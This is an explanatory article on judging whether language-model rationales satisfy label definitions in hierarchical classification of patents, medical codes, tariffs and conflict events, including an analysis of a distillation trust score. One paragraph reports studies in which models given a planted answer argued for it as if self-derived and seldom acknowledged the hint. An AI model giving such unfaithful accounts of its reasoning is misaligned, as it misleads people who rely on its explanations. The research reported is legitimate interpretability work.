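# Checking whether a model's explanation matches the definition of the class it predicts, in hierarchical classification

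## Rationales, label definitions and three meanings of "faithful"

Hierarchical text classification assigns a document to classes arranged in levels, from broad to narrow. Patent offices file inventions and hospitals record diagnoses this way, and political scientists use similar schemes to sort news reports of protests and violence. A large language model can pick the labels and write a short reason for each. Because the classes have written definitions, a reader can check whether each reason shows that the document meets the definition of the chosen class.

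Suppose a model places a patent in H04L, the class for the transmission of digital information, but the reason it gives describes only the structure of an antenna. Yoo, Zhang and Cao (2025), in *Self-Filtered Distillation with LLM-generated Trust Indicators for Reliable Patent Classification*, use this as an illustration, rather than a measured case, to explain how they score such reasons. The example also appears in the instructions for their human raters, where a reason like this scores 2 out of 5 for alignment with the class. A reason about pharmaceutical compositions scores 1, and one that explains data transmission protocols and error correction scores 5.

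The label itself may well be right, because a patent on digital transmission can easily include an antenna. The fault lies in the reason.

### The basic terms

A *rationale* is the written reason a model gives for its label. Yoo and colleagues ask for a rationale of fewer than sixty words. The sample in their prompt justifies the class B25B by citing a wrench's adjustable jaws and its handle for applying torque.

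A *label definition* is the text that states what an item must be or contain to belong to a class, and what the class excludes. For example, the US patent office's *CPC definition H04L* (USPTO, 2025) gives the scope of H04L, a class in the Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC), as "Transmission of signals having been supplied in digital form". This includes data transmission and telegraphic communication, but arrangements common to telegraphy and telephony belong in H04M. Antennas belong in H01Q, which covers conductors that radiate or collect signal energy, according to *CPC Definition* (USPTO, 2026). The antenna rationale would therefore be a decent one for H01Q.

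A definition can depend heavily on what it excludes. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) uses codebooks, the documents in which social scientists define their categories for the people who label texts. One of these, for political violence in Pakistan, defines a riot as a violent clash between sizeable groups, or an informal crowd that turns violent, but excludes cases where either group is a state force. A fight between students and police therefore counts as a "violent political demonstration" under this codebook, even if a newspaper would call it a riot.

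A *taxonomy* is a set of classes arranged in levels, in which every class below the top has a parent. In the Cooperative Patent Classification's *scheme H04L*, the parent of H04L is H04 (electric communication technique), and the parent of H04 is H (electricity). H04 and H are both ancestors of H04L. Siblings are classes that share a parent. H04B is a sibling of H04L and covers transmission regardless of the nature of the information, according to USPTO's *H04B Transmission*. Leaves are the classes at the bottom. A residual class holds what its siblings exclude. For example, the group H04L 23/00 holds systems that several neighbouring groups do not cover.

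The International Patent Classification, a close relative of the CPC, has 8 sections, 129 classes, 639 subclasses, 7,314 groups and 61,397 subgroups, according to *Reasoning for Hierarchical Text Classification* (Jiang, Sun and Goetz, 2025). One path runs from section A (human necessities) through agriculture, then planting, sowing and fertilising, to A01C 3/06 (manure distributors). Patent offices use "class" only for the second level, while writers on classification use it for a category at any level.

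### Entailment and its direction

What it means for a rationale to "establish" a definition's conditions is usually explained in terms of *entailment*. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) define a text as entailing a sentence if the sentence is true in every possible world in which the text is true, with the meanings of the words held fixed. For example, "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight", although the grammatical form of the two sentences does not guarantee it.

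*Natural language inference* (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) gives the example of a caption about a woman talking on the phone next to a dog. The caption entails that she is on the phone and contradicts the claim that she is asleep. It neither entails nor contradicts the claim that she is walking the dog, so the label for that claim is "neutral".

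The right verdict on the antenna rationale is also neutral. From "the device has an antenna", common knowledge lets a reader infer that the device sends or receives signals, but not that the signals are supplied in digital form, since an antenna can serve an analogue radio or a digital one. The rationale therefore doesn't contradict the definition of H04L, but it doesn't establish the deciding condition either. By contrast, a rationale that justifies the label "riot" by describing one clash between students and police contradicts the riot codebook's definition, which excludes state forces.

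For this check, the rationale must be the premise and the class definition the hypothesis. A better rationale for H04L is "The device adds check bits to digital data packets before sending them over a cable." This entails that the device transmits signals supplied in digital form. The reverse does not hold, because many inventions transmit digital signals without check bits or cables. A rationale should contain details of the particular invention, so a test that required the definition to entail the rationale would penalize every rationale for being specific. Annotation guidelines that Poliak reprints apply the same rule to text in general, requiring the premise to entail the hypothesis but not the reverse.

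The same guidelines require the premise to entail the whole hypothesis, so a rationale that establishes only one of a definition's several required conditions does not entail the definition. When a definition offers alternatives, one is enough. For example, a rationale for "riot" can describe either two groups clashing or a single crowd turning violent. Entailment also depends on which text is the premise, while a similarity measure gives the same result in either order. This is one reason not to treat Class Entailment Alignment (CEA), the embedding score that Yoo and colleagues illustrate with the antenna, as an entailment test, despite its name.

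In practice, NLI is looser than the possible-worlds definition. Under the guidelines, annotators can accept inferences that are very probable but not certain, and can assume common knowledge, such as that a company has a CEO. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this "entailment by democracy", because the correct label depends on what typical annotators think follows. They point out that readers often take "some students managed to pass" to imply that others failed, which doesn't strictly follow. This looseness may be fine for everyday language, but a label definition is a rule and may be deliberately narrower than ordinary usage. An annotator who assumes that modern radios are digital might accept the antenna rationale.

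### What a rationale can be faithful to

Entailment shows only whether the definition's conditions follow if the rationale is true. Arkoudas and Batzoglou make a parallel point about arguments. Logic can show that premises entail a conclusion, but whether the premises are true depends on the world. A further question is whether the rationale has anything to do with how the model reached its label. People use "faithful" for all three properties, so it helps to name them separately.

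*Definition alignment* is how fully a rationale establishes what the predicted label's definition requires. *Grounding* is whether the rationale's claims are true of the input. *Process faithfulness* is whether the rationale describes what drove the prediction. The cases below are invented, and the values in the last column are stipulated because they can't be determined from the rationale alone.

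| Input and predicted label | Rationale | Aligned with the definition? | True of the input? | Reports what drove the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent on error checking in a digital radio link; H04L (correct) | "The device has a folded antenna." | No | Yes | Yes: the model reacted to the word "antenna" |
| Patent on an analogue amplifier; H04L (wrong) | "The device sends digital data packets over a cable." | Yes | No | No: the model reacted to the word "signal" |
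| Patent on error checking in a digital radio link; H04L (correct) | "The device adds check bits to digital packets before sending them." | Yes | Yes | No: the prompt happened to contain the code H04L |
| News report of one clash between students and police; riot (wrong) | "A crowd of students fought the police." | No | Yes | Yes: the model relied on the everyday sense of "riot" |

The top row shows a correct label with a wrong reason, an error that counting correct labels would never reveal. The problem in the amplifier row is harder to detect, because comparing only the rationale with the definition would show no mismatch.

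Real outputs are often less clear-cut. Halterman and Keith give an example from Mistral-7B, a small open model, which labelled a news story about a demonstration by Shia schoolboys in Pakistan. The demonstration ended in "scuffles and firing" at a barricade manned by Rangers, a state force. The model predicted "violent political demonstration", and its explanation closely followed the definition, citing a crowd that mobilised over a political event and then became violent. It also wrote that both the crowd and the Rangers had initiated the violence, but nothing in the story shows who started it. The rationale is therefore well aligned with the definition and mostly grounded in the story, with one invented detail that the label didn't require.

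Jiang and colleagues checked two of these questions separately when they prepared training data. They had GPT-5 write step-by-step explanations of patent codes, then checked by hand whether the explanation of each code was correct and whether it cited evidence present in the patent. They kept only the examples that passed both checks.

### Why nobody can read process faithfulness off the page

The narrowest sense of "faithful" is also the most established in research on explanations. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use the word for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They argue that human judges cannot assess faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because a judge who already understood the model would not need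 one. Their judgments measure plausibility instead. An expert who finds that a patent rationale matches the definition well has learned something about alignment and perhaps grounding, but nothing yet about process.

There is good evidence for this gap. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers planted an answer in the prompt. Models usually gave the planted answer and then argued for it as if they had worked it out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and the paper cites other researchers' warning that such tests can overstate the problem. Still, an earlier coder's guess in a classifier's prompt is much like a planted answer.

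Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful explanation. The stated steps must make a difference to the answer, the answer must depend on them, the explanation must include every critical cause, and the reasoning should meet the standards of the field. They soften the last condition because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. The antenna row of the table is an example.

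In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) scored truth and process faithfulness on the same explanations. Each of their questions has an unstated intermediate link. For example, in a question about the home country of the director of the film *Persona*, the link is Ingmar Bergman. They checked whether the model's explanation named the right link, and separately whether they could detect the named link in the model's internal activations. When Gemma-2-27B answered correctly, its explanations named the right link 77.8% of the time, and the named link was detected in its activations 68.8% of the time. For wrong answers the figures were 55.6% and 60.2%, so the second score was the higher one. Detecting a concept inside a model is weaker evidence than showing that it affected the answer, but the two scores don't track each other closely enough for one to replace the other.

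Measuring process faithfulness is hard even with access to the model. A common approach is to keep only the words in the explanation and check whether the model's confidence holds (*sufficiency*), or to delete those words and check whether it drops (*comprehensiveness*). *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025) applies both measures to medical experts' rationales for the primary site of a cancer, because expert rationales are assumed to be plausible but may not match what the model uses. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Both measures also assume that the explanation consists of pieces of the input, so they don't apply directly to a rationale in the model's own words.

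*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers a test that suits free text. It treats an explanation as faithful to the extent that it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. For example, an observer who read that the model chose H04L because of digital packets would expect the label to change when someone rewrites the patent to use an analogue signal instead.

Other papers use these terms differently. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful if it coherently supports the model's answer, whether or not the answer is correct, with OpenAI's o3 as the judge. This is similar to definition alignment but involves no definition. In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) compares explanations with the words that are predictive in a simple, transparent classifier, and notes that this does not measure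 faithfulness to the language model's internal reasoning. Halterman and Keith ask whether models "faithfully follow" a codebook, which concerns the predictions more than the reasons. *Definition adherence* is a better name for that, and researchers can test it by attaching definitions to the wrong label names, which is called a swap test.

### Who needs the check

Jiang and colleagues point out that patent examiners rely on the supporting evidence as well as the code. A misfiled patent can drop out of the searches that examiners run for earlier inventions. Alignment and grounding therefore matter most to examiners. If the rationale shows that the patent meets the definition, and the patent contains what the rationale describes, the filing is correct regardless of how the model reached its prediction.

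Clinical coders, who turn medical records into diagnosis codes, can use a rationale in a similar way when they check a code against the record. Shanklin and colleagues say that other uses require process faithfulness, such as when a clinician wants to know whether the model based its diagnosis on medically relevant evidence, or when a developer reads an explanation of an error to find and remove the feature that caused it. A well-aligned, well-grounded rationale could still lead that developer to the wrong feature.

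For social scientists, the danger is that a model will apply the common meaning of a word instead of the project's definition. Halterman and Keith give the example of "protest". The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records demonstrations in the United States, counts rallies in support of a person or issue as protests, while CAMEO, another widely used scheme, does not count gatherings in support of a person or policy. A rationale such as "people gathered in the square to support the president" gives a researcher a chance to catch a mismatch that the label alone would not reveal.

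Some people also train small models on the rationales of large ones, a practice called distillation. Yoo and colleagues introduced the antenna example in this setting. A small model that learns from thousands of rationales will also learn their errors, including a habit of justifying H04L by antennas. For this use, a rationale needs to connect the right features of the patent to the right class, and it matters little whether it describes what happened inside the large model. With millions of patents in the training set, no one will check those connections by hand.

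## What a definition requires when classes form a hierarchy

Entries in a large official taxonomy usually have to be read together with the levels above them, unlike the Pakistan codebook's definition of a riot, which a reader can apply almost on its own. For example, the patent group H01F 1/053 is titled "containing rare earth metals", but many things that contain rare earth metals do not belong in it, because the title only completes a phrase that begins several levels higher. The *Guide to the International Patent Classification* (2026), the manual from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), which runs the scheme, gives the whole phrase. The group covers magnets of inorganic materials characterised by their coercivity (the ability to resist losing magnetism), specifically hard magnetic alloys containing rare earth metals. A rationale that mentions only the neodymium in an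 alloy therefore matches the title but doesn't establish that the invention is a magnet.

### Membership as a formula

One formula covers most cases. Let P be the parent of a class C, let K be the conditions that C adds, and let E₁ to Eₙ be the things that C excludes. Then:

x belongs to C ⇔ x belongs to P, and x meets K, and x falls under none of E₁, …, Eₙ

P has a parent too, so the formula applies again at each step up. An item belongs to a leaf only if it meets the added conditions and avoids the exclusions at every level. H01F 1/053 is at the bottom of a path of ten titles, so a rationale for it can fall short at any of the ten.

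A residual class usually has no conditions of its own. If C₁ to Cₖ are all the other children of P, the residual class R is what remains:

R = P − (C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cₖ)

Actual schemes are less regular than the formula. WIPO describes the titles of sections and classes as loose indications of content, and titles are meant to be precise only from the subclass down. A subclass also covers whatever the titles of its main groups specifically state, even if its own title does not. An exclusion in a group can also narrow the subclass above it. For example, B43K covers implements for writing or drawing, but a reference in one of its groups places the writing points of recording instruments in G01D, so all of B43K excludes them. Finding the full definition of a subclass therefore requires reading its children as well as its ancestors.

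### Conditions that the title leaves out

Class titles in the International Patent Classification (IPC) are short because there are so many of them. Jiang and colleagues' counts for each level of the IPC give an average of about 96 subgroups per subclass. Dots in front of a title stand for the titles above it. For example, one subgroup of G01N 33 is titled only "blood", but its place in the hierarchy narrows this to the physical analysis of blood.

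Some class titles omit limits set by higher levels of the hierarchy. H01S 3/05 is titled "Construction or shape of optical resonators", but it covers only laser resonators because it falls under a main group for lasers. WIPO similarly warns that when a subclass is limited to one kind of apparatus, a group for bearings within it covers only features peculiar to the bearings of that apparatus. A rationale that describes a general-purpose bearing would match the group's title but fall outside its scope.

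Exclusions pass down the same way, since a reference after the title of a subclass or group applies to everything below it. A checker that compares a rationale only with the leaf's text will miss both kinds of inherited requirement.

Which ancestors count towards a class's definition depends on the classification scheme. Customs officers classify traded goods with the Harmonized System, and the World Customs Organization's *General rules for the interpretation of the harmonized system* gives the titles of sections and chapters no legal force. The wording of the headings and the section and chapter notes determines the classification. Citing a chapter's title in a rationale therefore does nothing to establish that a product belongs in a class.

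The rule books also define ordinary words such as "and", but they define them differently. In the IPC, "A and B" requires both A and B in the same embodiment of the invention. American hospitals use ICD-10-CM, the US version of the International Classification of Diseases. Its rules are in the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), from the federal agencies for public health insurance (CMS) and health statistics (NCHS). Under these rules, "and" in a title means "and" or "or", so the subcategory for tuberculosis of bones and joints also includes tuberculosis of the bones alone.

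When "with" links two conditions in a code title, coders presume that the conditions are related, even if the doctor didn't write that they are. This doesn't apply if the record clearly states that they are unrelated or if another guideline requires a documented link. A rationale that shows only that the patient has both conditions can therefore be enough to match the code's definition. An annotator for natural language inference who didn't know this rule would probably mark the causal link as neutral.

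### Exclusions and references to other classes

An IPC exclusion usually appears in brackets after a title. For example, A47B 25/00 covers card tables and tables for other games, but a reference assigns billiard tables to A63D 15/00. A billiard table meets every positive condition of A47B 25/00, because it is a table for a game other than cards, but the reference excludes it. WIPO calls such a reference a *limiting reference*.

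Other references look similar but exclude nothing. An *informative reference* points searchers to related material that would fall outside the class even without the reference. An *application-oriented reference* points from a general class to places that cover the same thing adapted to a particular use. USPTO's definition page for A47C, the CPC class for chairs, sofas and beds, lists one for children's furniture. WIPO's rule for the IPC is to classify an invention in both the general and the specialised place if its essential features concern both. A child's chair with a new joint that would improve any chair could therefore belong in A47C as well as in the children's class. A checker that treated every cross-reference as an exclusion would reject a correct rationale for putting this chair in A47C.

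ICD-10-CM marks the difference with two kinds of note. An Excludes1 note means coders should not use the two codes together, typically because the conditions cannot occur together, such as the congenital and acquired forms of a disease. An Excludes2 note means only that the excluded condition is not part of this code. A patient may have both conditions, in which case the coder can use both codes.

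Excludes1 has an exception that allows both codes when the two conditions are unrelated. CMS and NCHS use teeth grinding as an example. Code F45.8, "Other somatoform disorders", includes teeth grinding but has an Excludes1 note for the sleep-related kind, which is G47.63. Teeth grinding therefore gets only one of these codes. But F45.8 also covers psychogenic dysmenorrhea, which is period pain with a psychological cause. If a patient has that and also grinds her teeth in her sleep, both codes are correct.

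The x in the formula is therefore a condition, and one medical record can contain several. A rationale for F45.8 has to make clear which condition it is about. If it cites the period pain, the exclusion note on teeth grinding does not apply, even though the excluded condition appears in the same record.

### Residual classes

The IPC's G06Q 99/00 is a standard residual class, holding subject matter that the other groups of its subclass do not provide for, which is the formula for R in words. F21K 99/00, for light sources, is residual to the entire IPC, so subtracting its siblings is not enough. It also excludes candles, incandescent lamps and lasers, because other subclasses cover them. A99Z, the last-resort class for section A, does have a positive condition, which is that its contents must be more closely related to the subclasses of section A than to anything else.

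No short rationale can prove membership in such a class. By Jiang and colleagues' counts, a subclass has eleven groups on average, so a rationale for a typical "99/00" group would have to rule out about ten alternatives, and one for F21K 99/00 would have to rule out every suitable place in the scheme. Yoo and colleagues allow fewer than sixty words. It is more realistic to require the rationale to describe the item specifically enough for someone else to compare it with the sibling classes, since saying that it does not fit anywhere else only restates the label.

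Ordinary groups can also become residual classes. An item that belongs in a subgroup should not go in the parent group, so a parent used as a final label holds only items that fit none of its subgroups. WIPO calls this remainder the group's *specific scope*. Adding a subgroup shrinks the parent's specific scope, but the parent's title can stay the same. A rationale that previously justified the parent label may now describe an item that belongs in the new subgroup.

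The medical guidelines distinguish two kinds of residual code. An "other" code applies when the record gives detail for which no specific code exists. An "unspecified" code applies when the record gives too little detail to choose a specific code. A rationale for "other" must therefore name the condition that has no specific code, while a rationale for "unspecified" must identify what is missing from the record. In categories with no "unspecified" code, "other" may have to cover both cases.

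### When more than one class fits

An item can meet the full definitions of two classes at once. Some schemes rank the classes, and the correct label is then the highest-ranked class that fits. Under such a scheme, a rationale can show that an item meets a class's full definition and still support the wrong label, because a higher-ranked class also fits.

The tariff rules are the clearest case, since goods normally end up under one heading. WCO sets out three tests, and customs officers move to the next only when the one before fails:

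- The heading with the most specific description wins. Carpets made for cars go under carpets, not under car accessories.
- For mixtures, composite goods and retail sets, the component that gives the whole its essential character decides. A boxed meal of uncooked spaghetti, grated cheese and tomato sauce goes under the heading for the spaghetti.
- If both tests fail, the heading that comes last in numerical order wins, out of those with an equal claim.

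The last test depends only on the order of the heading numbers, not on the goods themselves. A complete rationale for a label chosen this way would describe the item, show that the other two tests fail, and cite the numerical order. Goods that no heading fits are classified with the goods to which they are "most akin".

An officer may compare subheadings only with others at the same level, so the officer decides the upper level before looking at the texts below it. This is a legal reason for giving a rationale level by level.

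Most of the IPC has no general ranking and defaults to the *common rule*, which is to classify an invention in all appropriate places. Some areas do apply a ranking, but its direction varies. Under the *first place priority rule*, the classifier takes the first group at each level that covers any part of the invention, and under the *last place priority rule*, the last such group. The same rationale could thus support opposite choices in two subclasses. A few places have their own rules, such as C08L, which covers compositions of large molecules such as plastics. Classification there depends on the ingredient present in the highest proportion, so a rationale needs to give the proportions, which a general description of the material could easily omit.

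Single groups can also take precedence over others. WIPO illustrates this with three imaginary groups for mechanical, hydraulic and chemical means, where the last two take precedence over the first. Hydraulic means are a kind of mechanical means, so the rule excludes them from the mechanical group. Chemical means are not mechanical, so the rule matters only when an invention combines chemical and mechanical means. The phrase "takes precedence" can therefore either add an exclusion to a definition or only determine where combinations are filed, and the wording alone does not show which.

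Where no ranking applies, several labels can be right. A mechanical device may belong in one group for its construction, in another for its material and in a third for its controls. The IPC treaty requires patent offices to give all the symbols that represent the invention, with the most adequate one first. ICD-10-CM sometimes requires two codes in a fixed order. For dementia with Parkinson's disease, the coder lists the Parkinson's code before the dementia code, which can never come first. A rationale for the dementia code must also show that the patient has the underlying disease.

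Datasets differ in how many classes they record for each patent. Emer, Lippi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models, Encoder Architectures and Hybrid Approaches for Patent Classification*, used about 70,000 US patents with one or more subclass labels each, and let their models predict up to seven. Jiang and colleagues kept only the main IPC label, so a model that picks a patent's second legitimate class and justifies it perfectly still scores zero for the subclass. Emer and colleagues also note that expert examiners disagree about codes to a meaningful degree, so the official label is not always the only defensible one.

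### One subclass in full

The CPC subclass A47D, furniture for children, is small enough to examine in full. Suppose a model assigns a patent on a desk to this subclass and explains, "The desk has rounded corners and legs that extend as the child grows." The section and class titles in the table below come from Patent Classification Explorer's *A47D 1/00 Children's chairs*, and the rest comes from the USPTO's definition.

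| Level | Official text, shortened | What the rationale must establish | Does the desk rationale do so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section A | Human necessities | Nothing exact; the title indicates the field | Yes |
| Class A47 | Furniture; domestic articles or appliances; coffee mills and others | The item is furniture | Yes: it is a desk |
| Subclass A47D, title | Furniture specially adapted for children | The design of the item suits it to children | Yes: the legs and corners |
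| Subclass A47D, definition | Domestic furniture, if no other part of the scheme provides for it | The item is for the home, and no other place covers it | No |
| Subclass A47D, exclusion | Not school benches, desks or tables (A47B 39/00 and 41/00) | The item is not school furniture | No |

If the patent is for a classroom desk, the correct label is A47B 41/00, not A47D, even though the rationale fits the title of A47D well and may be entirely true of the patent. WIPO uses this exclusion to show that a limiting reference can matter as much as the title, because school benches and desks make up a considerable part of what the title seems to cover.

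As it stands, the rationale is neutral on the exclusion because it doesn't say where the desk would be used. A desk "for a child's bedroom" would meet the conditions on home and school use, while one "for primary-school classrooms" would contradict them. Most rationales for A47D don't need to deny a connection with schools. One that describes a cradle, for example, already rules out school desks, because a cradle is not a desk. A rationale needs an explicit statement only when the item resembles the excluded ones, and those are also the items that a model is most likely to confuse with a neighbouring class.

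The official definitions also have flaws. A47D's residual group, "Other nursery furniture", lists baby feeding cushions as an example, and so does its subgroup for devices that guide or support children. Under the IPC's rule on parents and subgroups, the cushion belongs in the subgroup, although the parent's own definition lists it. A more serious problem is in the entry for foldable chairs, which describes a tray that moves out of use, in the same words as the entry for movable trays. This looks like a copying mistake. A rationale about a chair's folding frame would fit the entry's title but not its printed definition, and the definition is surely at fault.

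### Taxonomies rewritten by language models

One way to address flaws like these is to revise the taxonomy itself. *Hierarchical Text Classification with LLM-Refined Taxonomies* (Golde, Jedema and colleagues, 2026) describes TaxMorph, a method that uses language models to do this. The model receives the whole taxonomy at once and returns a new path for each old one. It can rename a class, move it to another parent, insert a new class between two levels, or merge overlapping classes, but it does not create new leaves. A program then matches the old paths in the model's output to those in the original taxonomy, and a person checks the near matches, which made up 0.6% of cases.

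They tried this on taxonomies for Amazon products, book genres and the fields of research in Web of Science, a database of academic papers. Sonnet 3, an early Anthropic model, renamed 397 of the 584 Amazon classes. Its successor, Sonnet 3.5, moved 138 of the 145 lower-level classes in the Web of Science taxonomy to new parents.

Golde and colleagues measured the benefit by training a small classifier that compares each document with the class names. They scored it with macro-F1, which accounts for both missed and false labels and weights every class equally. The average score over the three datasets rose from 0.608 with the original taxonomies to 0.625 with the best rewritten ones. Book genres gained most, from 0.583 to 0.612. These gains are modest, and better wording may not explain all of them, because inserting or merging classes may also change how hard the task is.

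Names matter to a classifier of this kind. When the researchers replaced the original names with numerical codes that kept only the position in the hierarchy, the average fell to 0.542. Adding the ancestors' names to the leaf's name lowered the average slightly, to 0.599. But genre names mostly make sense alone, so that result would be a poor guide for the IPC, where a leaf may have a title such as "blood" that is unclear without its ancestors.

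Golde and colleagues also found that the original classes formed cleaner clusters in the model's embedding space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together, but the rewritten classes corresponded better to the model's mistakes. TaxMorph therefore fits the categories to the classifier. That may suit a bookshop, which can choose its own categories.

A patent office cannot, because the IPC exists under the Strasbourg Agreement of 1971 so that offices in different countries file the same subject matter in the same place, and searchers rely on that. US law requires coders to follow the ICD-10-CM guidelines, and the tariff headings have legal force. None of the taxonomies Golde and colleagues use for testing is backed by a treaty or law in this way.

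Official schemes change through a public process. EPO and USPTO's *CPC Notice of Changes 1926* (2026) altered one title in subclass H10P, modified the subclass's notes, added definitions and changed the indentation of two groups. Indentation determines a group's parent, so changing it can change the conditions the group inherits. In April 2026 the US International Trade Commission asked for public comment on the 2028 tariff schedule, with new subheadings for ambulances and mobile clinics, according to MLex's *USITC requests public input on 2028 tariff code report adding major revisions* (2026).

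An office could still use a rewritten taxonomy internally, provided that each class maps back to one official class. Classes that were only given clearer names could be mapped back, but merged classes could not, because the merged label doesn't show which official class to restore. The rationale would also have to satisfy the official definition. If a model sensibly grouped school desks with other children's furniture, a rationale for a classroom desk would satisfy the new definition, but the patent would still belong in A47B 41/00.

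## Scoring alignment by embedding similarity

One way to check a rationale against a definition automatically is to measure how alike the two texts are. A program called an encoder converts each text into a long list of numbers, its *embedding*, and texts on related subjects get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

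cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The value is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Yoo and colleagues use this measure, CEA, in Self-Filtered Distillation, their method for training small patent classifiers. It is one of three scores that determine how much each patent counts in training, and they consider it the most important. CEA needs no human raters and very little computing, so it can run on millions of patents, but it is less clear whether it measures definition alignment.

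### Self-Filtered Distillation step by step

The method uses a large *teacher* model to help train a small *student*. The teacher is Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba with about 30 billion parameters. It reads a patent's abstract or a representative claim and returns one or more subclass codes with a rationale. It does this three times for each patent x, producing three rationales.

*Self-consistency* (SC) is the degree to which these rationales agree with one another:

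SC(x) = mean of sim(rᵢ, rⱼ) over the pairs of rationales

Here sim is the similarity between two rationales, where 1 means full agreement. A rationale with high self-consistency can still be wrong, because a teacher can make the same mistake three times.

For CEA, a language model receives a subclass code and a request for a "concise, official definition" in a single sentence. A small public encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, then embeds this definition and the rationale. CEA is the mean cosine similarity between them:

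CEA(x) = mean of cos(e(r), e(d))

where e(r) is the embedding of a rationale and e(d) is the embedding of the definition.

The last score is *LLM Agreement Scoring* (LAS). A judge model, Qwen3-32B, receives the patent text, the predicted labels and the rationale, and gives a rating s from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 means that the rationale is completely illogical, irrelevant or hallucinatory, and 5 means that it directly justifies the labels. A sigmoid function converts the rating to a number between 0 and 1:

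LAS(x) = σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The judge belongs to the same model family as the teacher and may share some of its weaknesses, although Yoo and colleagues describe it as independent.

CEA compares the rationale only with the definition, so of the properties distinguished here, it can measure only definition alignment. The judge's input also includes the patent, so its rating mixes definition alignment with grounding. For example, Yoo and colleagues expect a low rating when a patent concerns data encryption but the rationale describes data compression. None of the three scores measures process faithfulness.

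The *Combined Trust Score* (CTS) is the plain average:

CTS(x) = (SC(x) + CEA(x) + LAS(x)) / 3

The student then trains on the patents with this score as a weight:

L = Σ 1{CTS(x) ≥ τ} · CTS(x) · Loss(f(x), y)

In this formula, f(x) is the student's prediction and y is the official label. The term 1{CTS(x) ≥ τ} is 1 if the trust score reaches the threshold τ and 0 otherwise, so patents below the threshold are excluded. Suppose a patent has an SC of 0.9, a CEA of 0.6 and a judge's rating of 5, which give it a trust score of 0.83. It counts for 83% of a full example if there is no threshold, but is excluded if the threshold is 0.9.

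This loss does not include the rationale's wording. The student learns the official labels, and the rationales only determine which patents it learns them from. In effect, the filter selects patents that the teacher could explain in terms close to the definition, and these may well be the easier ones.

### Results on two million patents

The experiments use USPTO-2M, which contains about two million US patents labeled with 637 subclasses. Yoo and colleagues treat these as CPC subclasses, but Lee and Hsiang (2019), in *Patent Classification by Fine-Tuning BERT Language Model*, describe them as IPC categories. They call the CPC a more specific and detailed version of the IPC, so the mismatch probably matters less for subclasses than it would for groups. Still, a definition from one scheme may not be the rule used to assign a label from the other.

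In most of the experiments, Yoo and colleagues train Qwen3-0.6B, a student model with 0.6 billion parameters. They score it in three ways. Micro-F1 pools all the label decisions, so common classes dominate it. Macro-F1 gives every class equal weight, however rare it is. Exact-match accuracy counts a patent as correct only if the student gets all its labels right and adds no others.

| Threshold on the trust score | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | Exact match |
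|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.821 | 0.401 | 0.648 |
| 0.5 | 0.820 | 0.400 | 0.646 |
| 0.6 | 0.828 | 0.421 | 0.660 |
| 0.7 | 0.837 | 0.439 | 0.677 |
| 0.8 | 0.890 | 0.462 | 0.793 |
| 0.9 | 0.960 | 0.404 | 0.930 |

Yoo and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.9 for their other experiments because it gives the best micro-F1 and exact-match accuracy. But macro-F1 peaks at 0.8 and then falls almost to its starting value. The strictest filter therefore helps with common classes but loses nearly all of the gain on rare ones, probably because few patents from rare classes pass it.

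The student has a micro-F1 of 0.960 but a macro-F1 of only 0.404, so it does badly on many classes. For instance, macro-F1 would be about 0.40 if about 270 of the 637 classes scored 0.96 and the rest scored zero.

Yoo and colleagues do not report what share of the patents passes each threshold, so it is hard to tell whether the 0.9 filter removes a few bad examples or most of the training set. A replication should report how many patents in each class pass each threshold.

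They also repeated the training at the 0.9 threshold with some of the scores left out, and compared each combination of scores with human ratings:

| Scores in the average | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | Exact match | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC, CEA and judge | 0.960 | 0.404 | 0.930 | 0.685 |
| CEA only | 0.952 | 0.367 | 0.922 | 0.612 |
| SC only | 0.932 | 0.354 | 0.898 | 0.623 |
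| Judge only | 0.893 | 0.355 | 0.844 | 0.528 |
| CEA and judge | 0.957 | 0.359 | 0.930 | 0.631 |
| SC and CEA | 0.922 | 0.346 | 0.859 | 0.584 |
| SC and judge | 0.797 | 0.262 | 0.695 | 0.475 |

This table is the main evidence for CEA. Removing CEA from the average cuts exact-match accuracy from 0.930 to 0.695, by far the largest drop. CEA alone reaches a micro-F1 of 0.952, close to the full method's 0.960. Yoo and colleagues conclude that without CEA, rationales often diverge from the formal definitions of the subclasses and cause severe misclassification.

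Three human annotators scored each of 1,000 rationales from 1 to 5 on logical consistency, alignment with the class definition, and technical plausibility. Their agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.641, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The trust score had a correlation of 0.685 with these ratings, so it accounts for a little under half of their variation.

That correlation is respectable for an automatic score, but it does not show how well CEA measures alignment specifically, because the human score combines all three criteria. A separate correlation between CEA and the alignment ratings would be more informative. Yoo and colleagues picked the 1,000 patents to have varied trust scores, and a sample with an unusually wide spread of scores tends to give a higher correlation than a random one.

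### What a trust score above 0.9 requires

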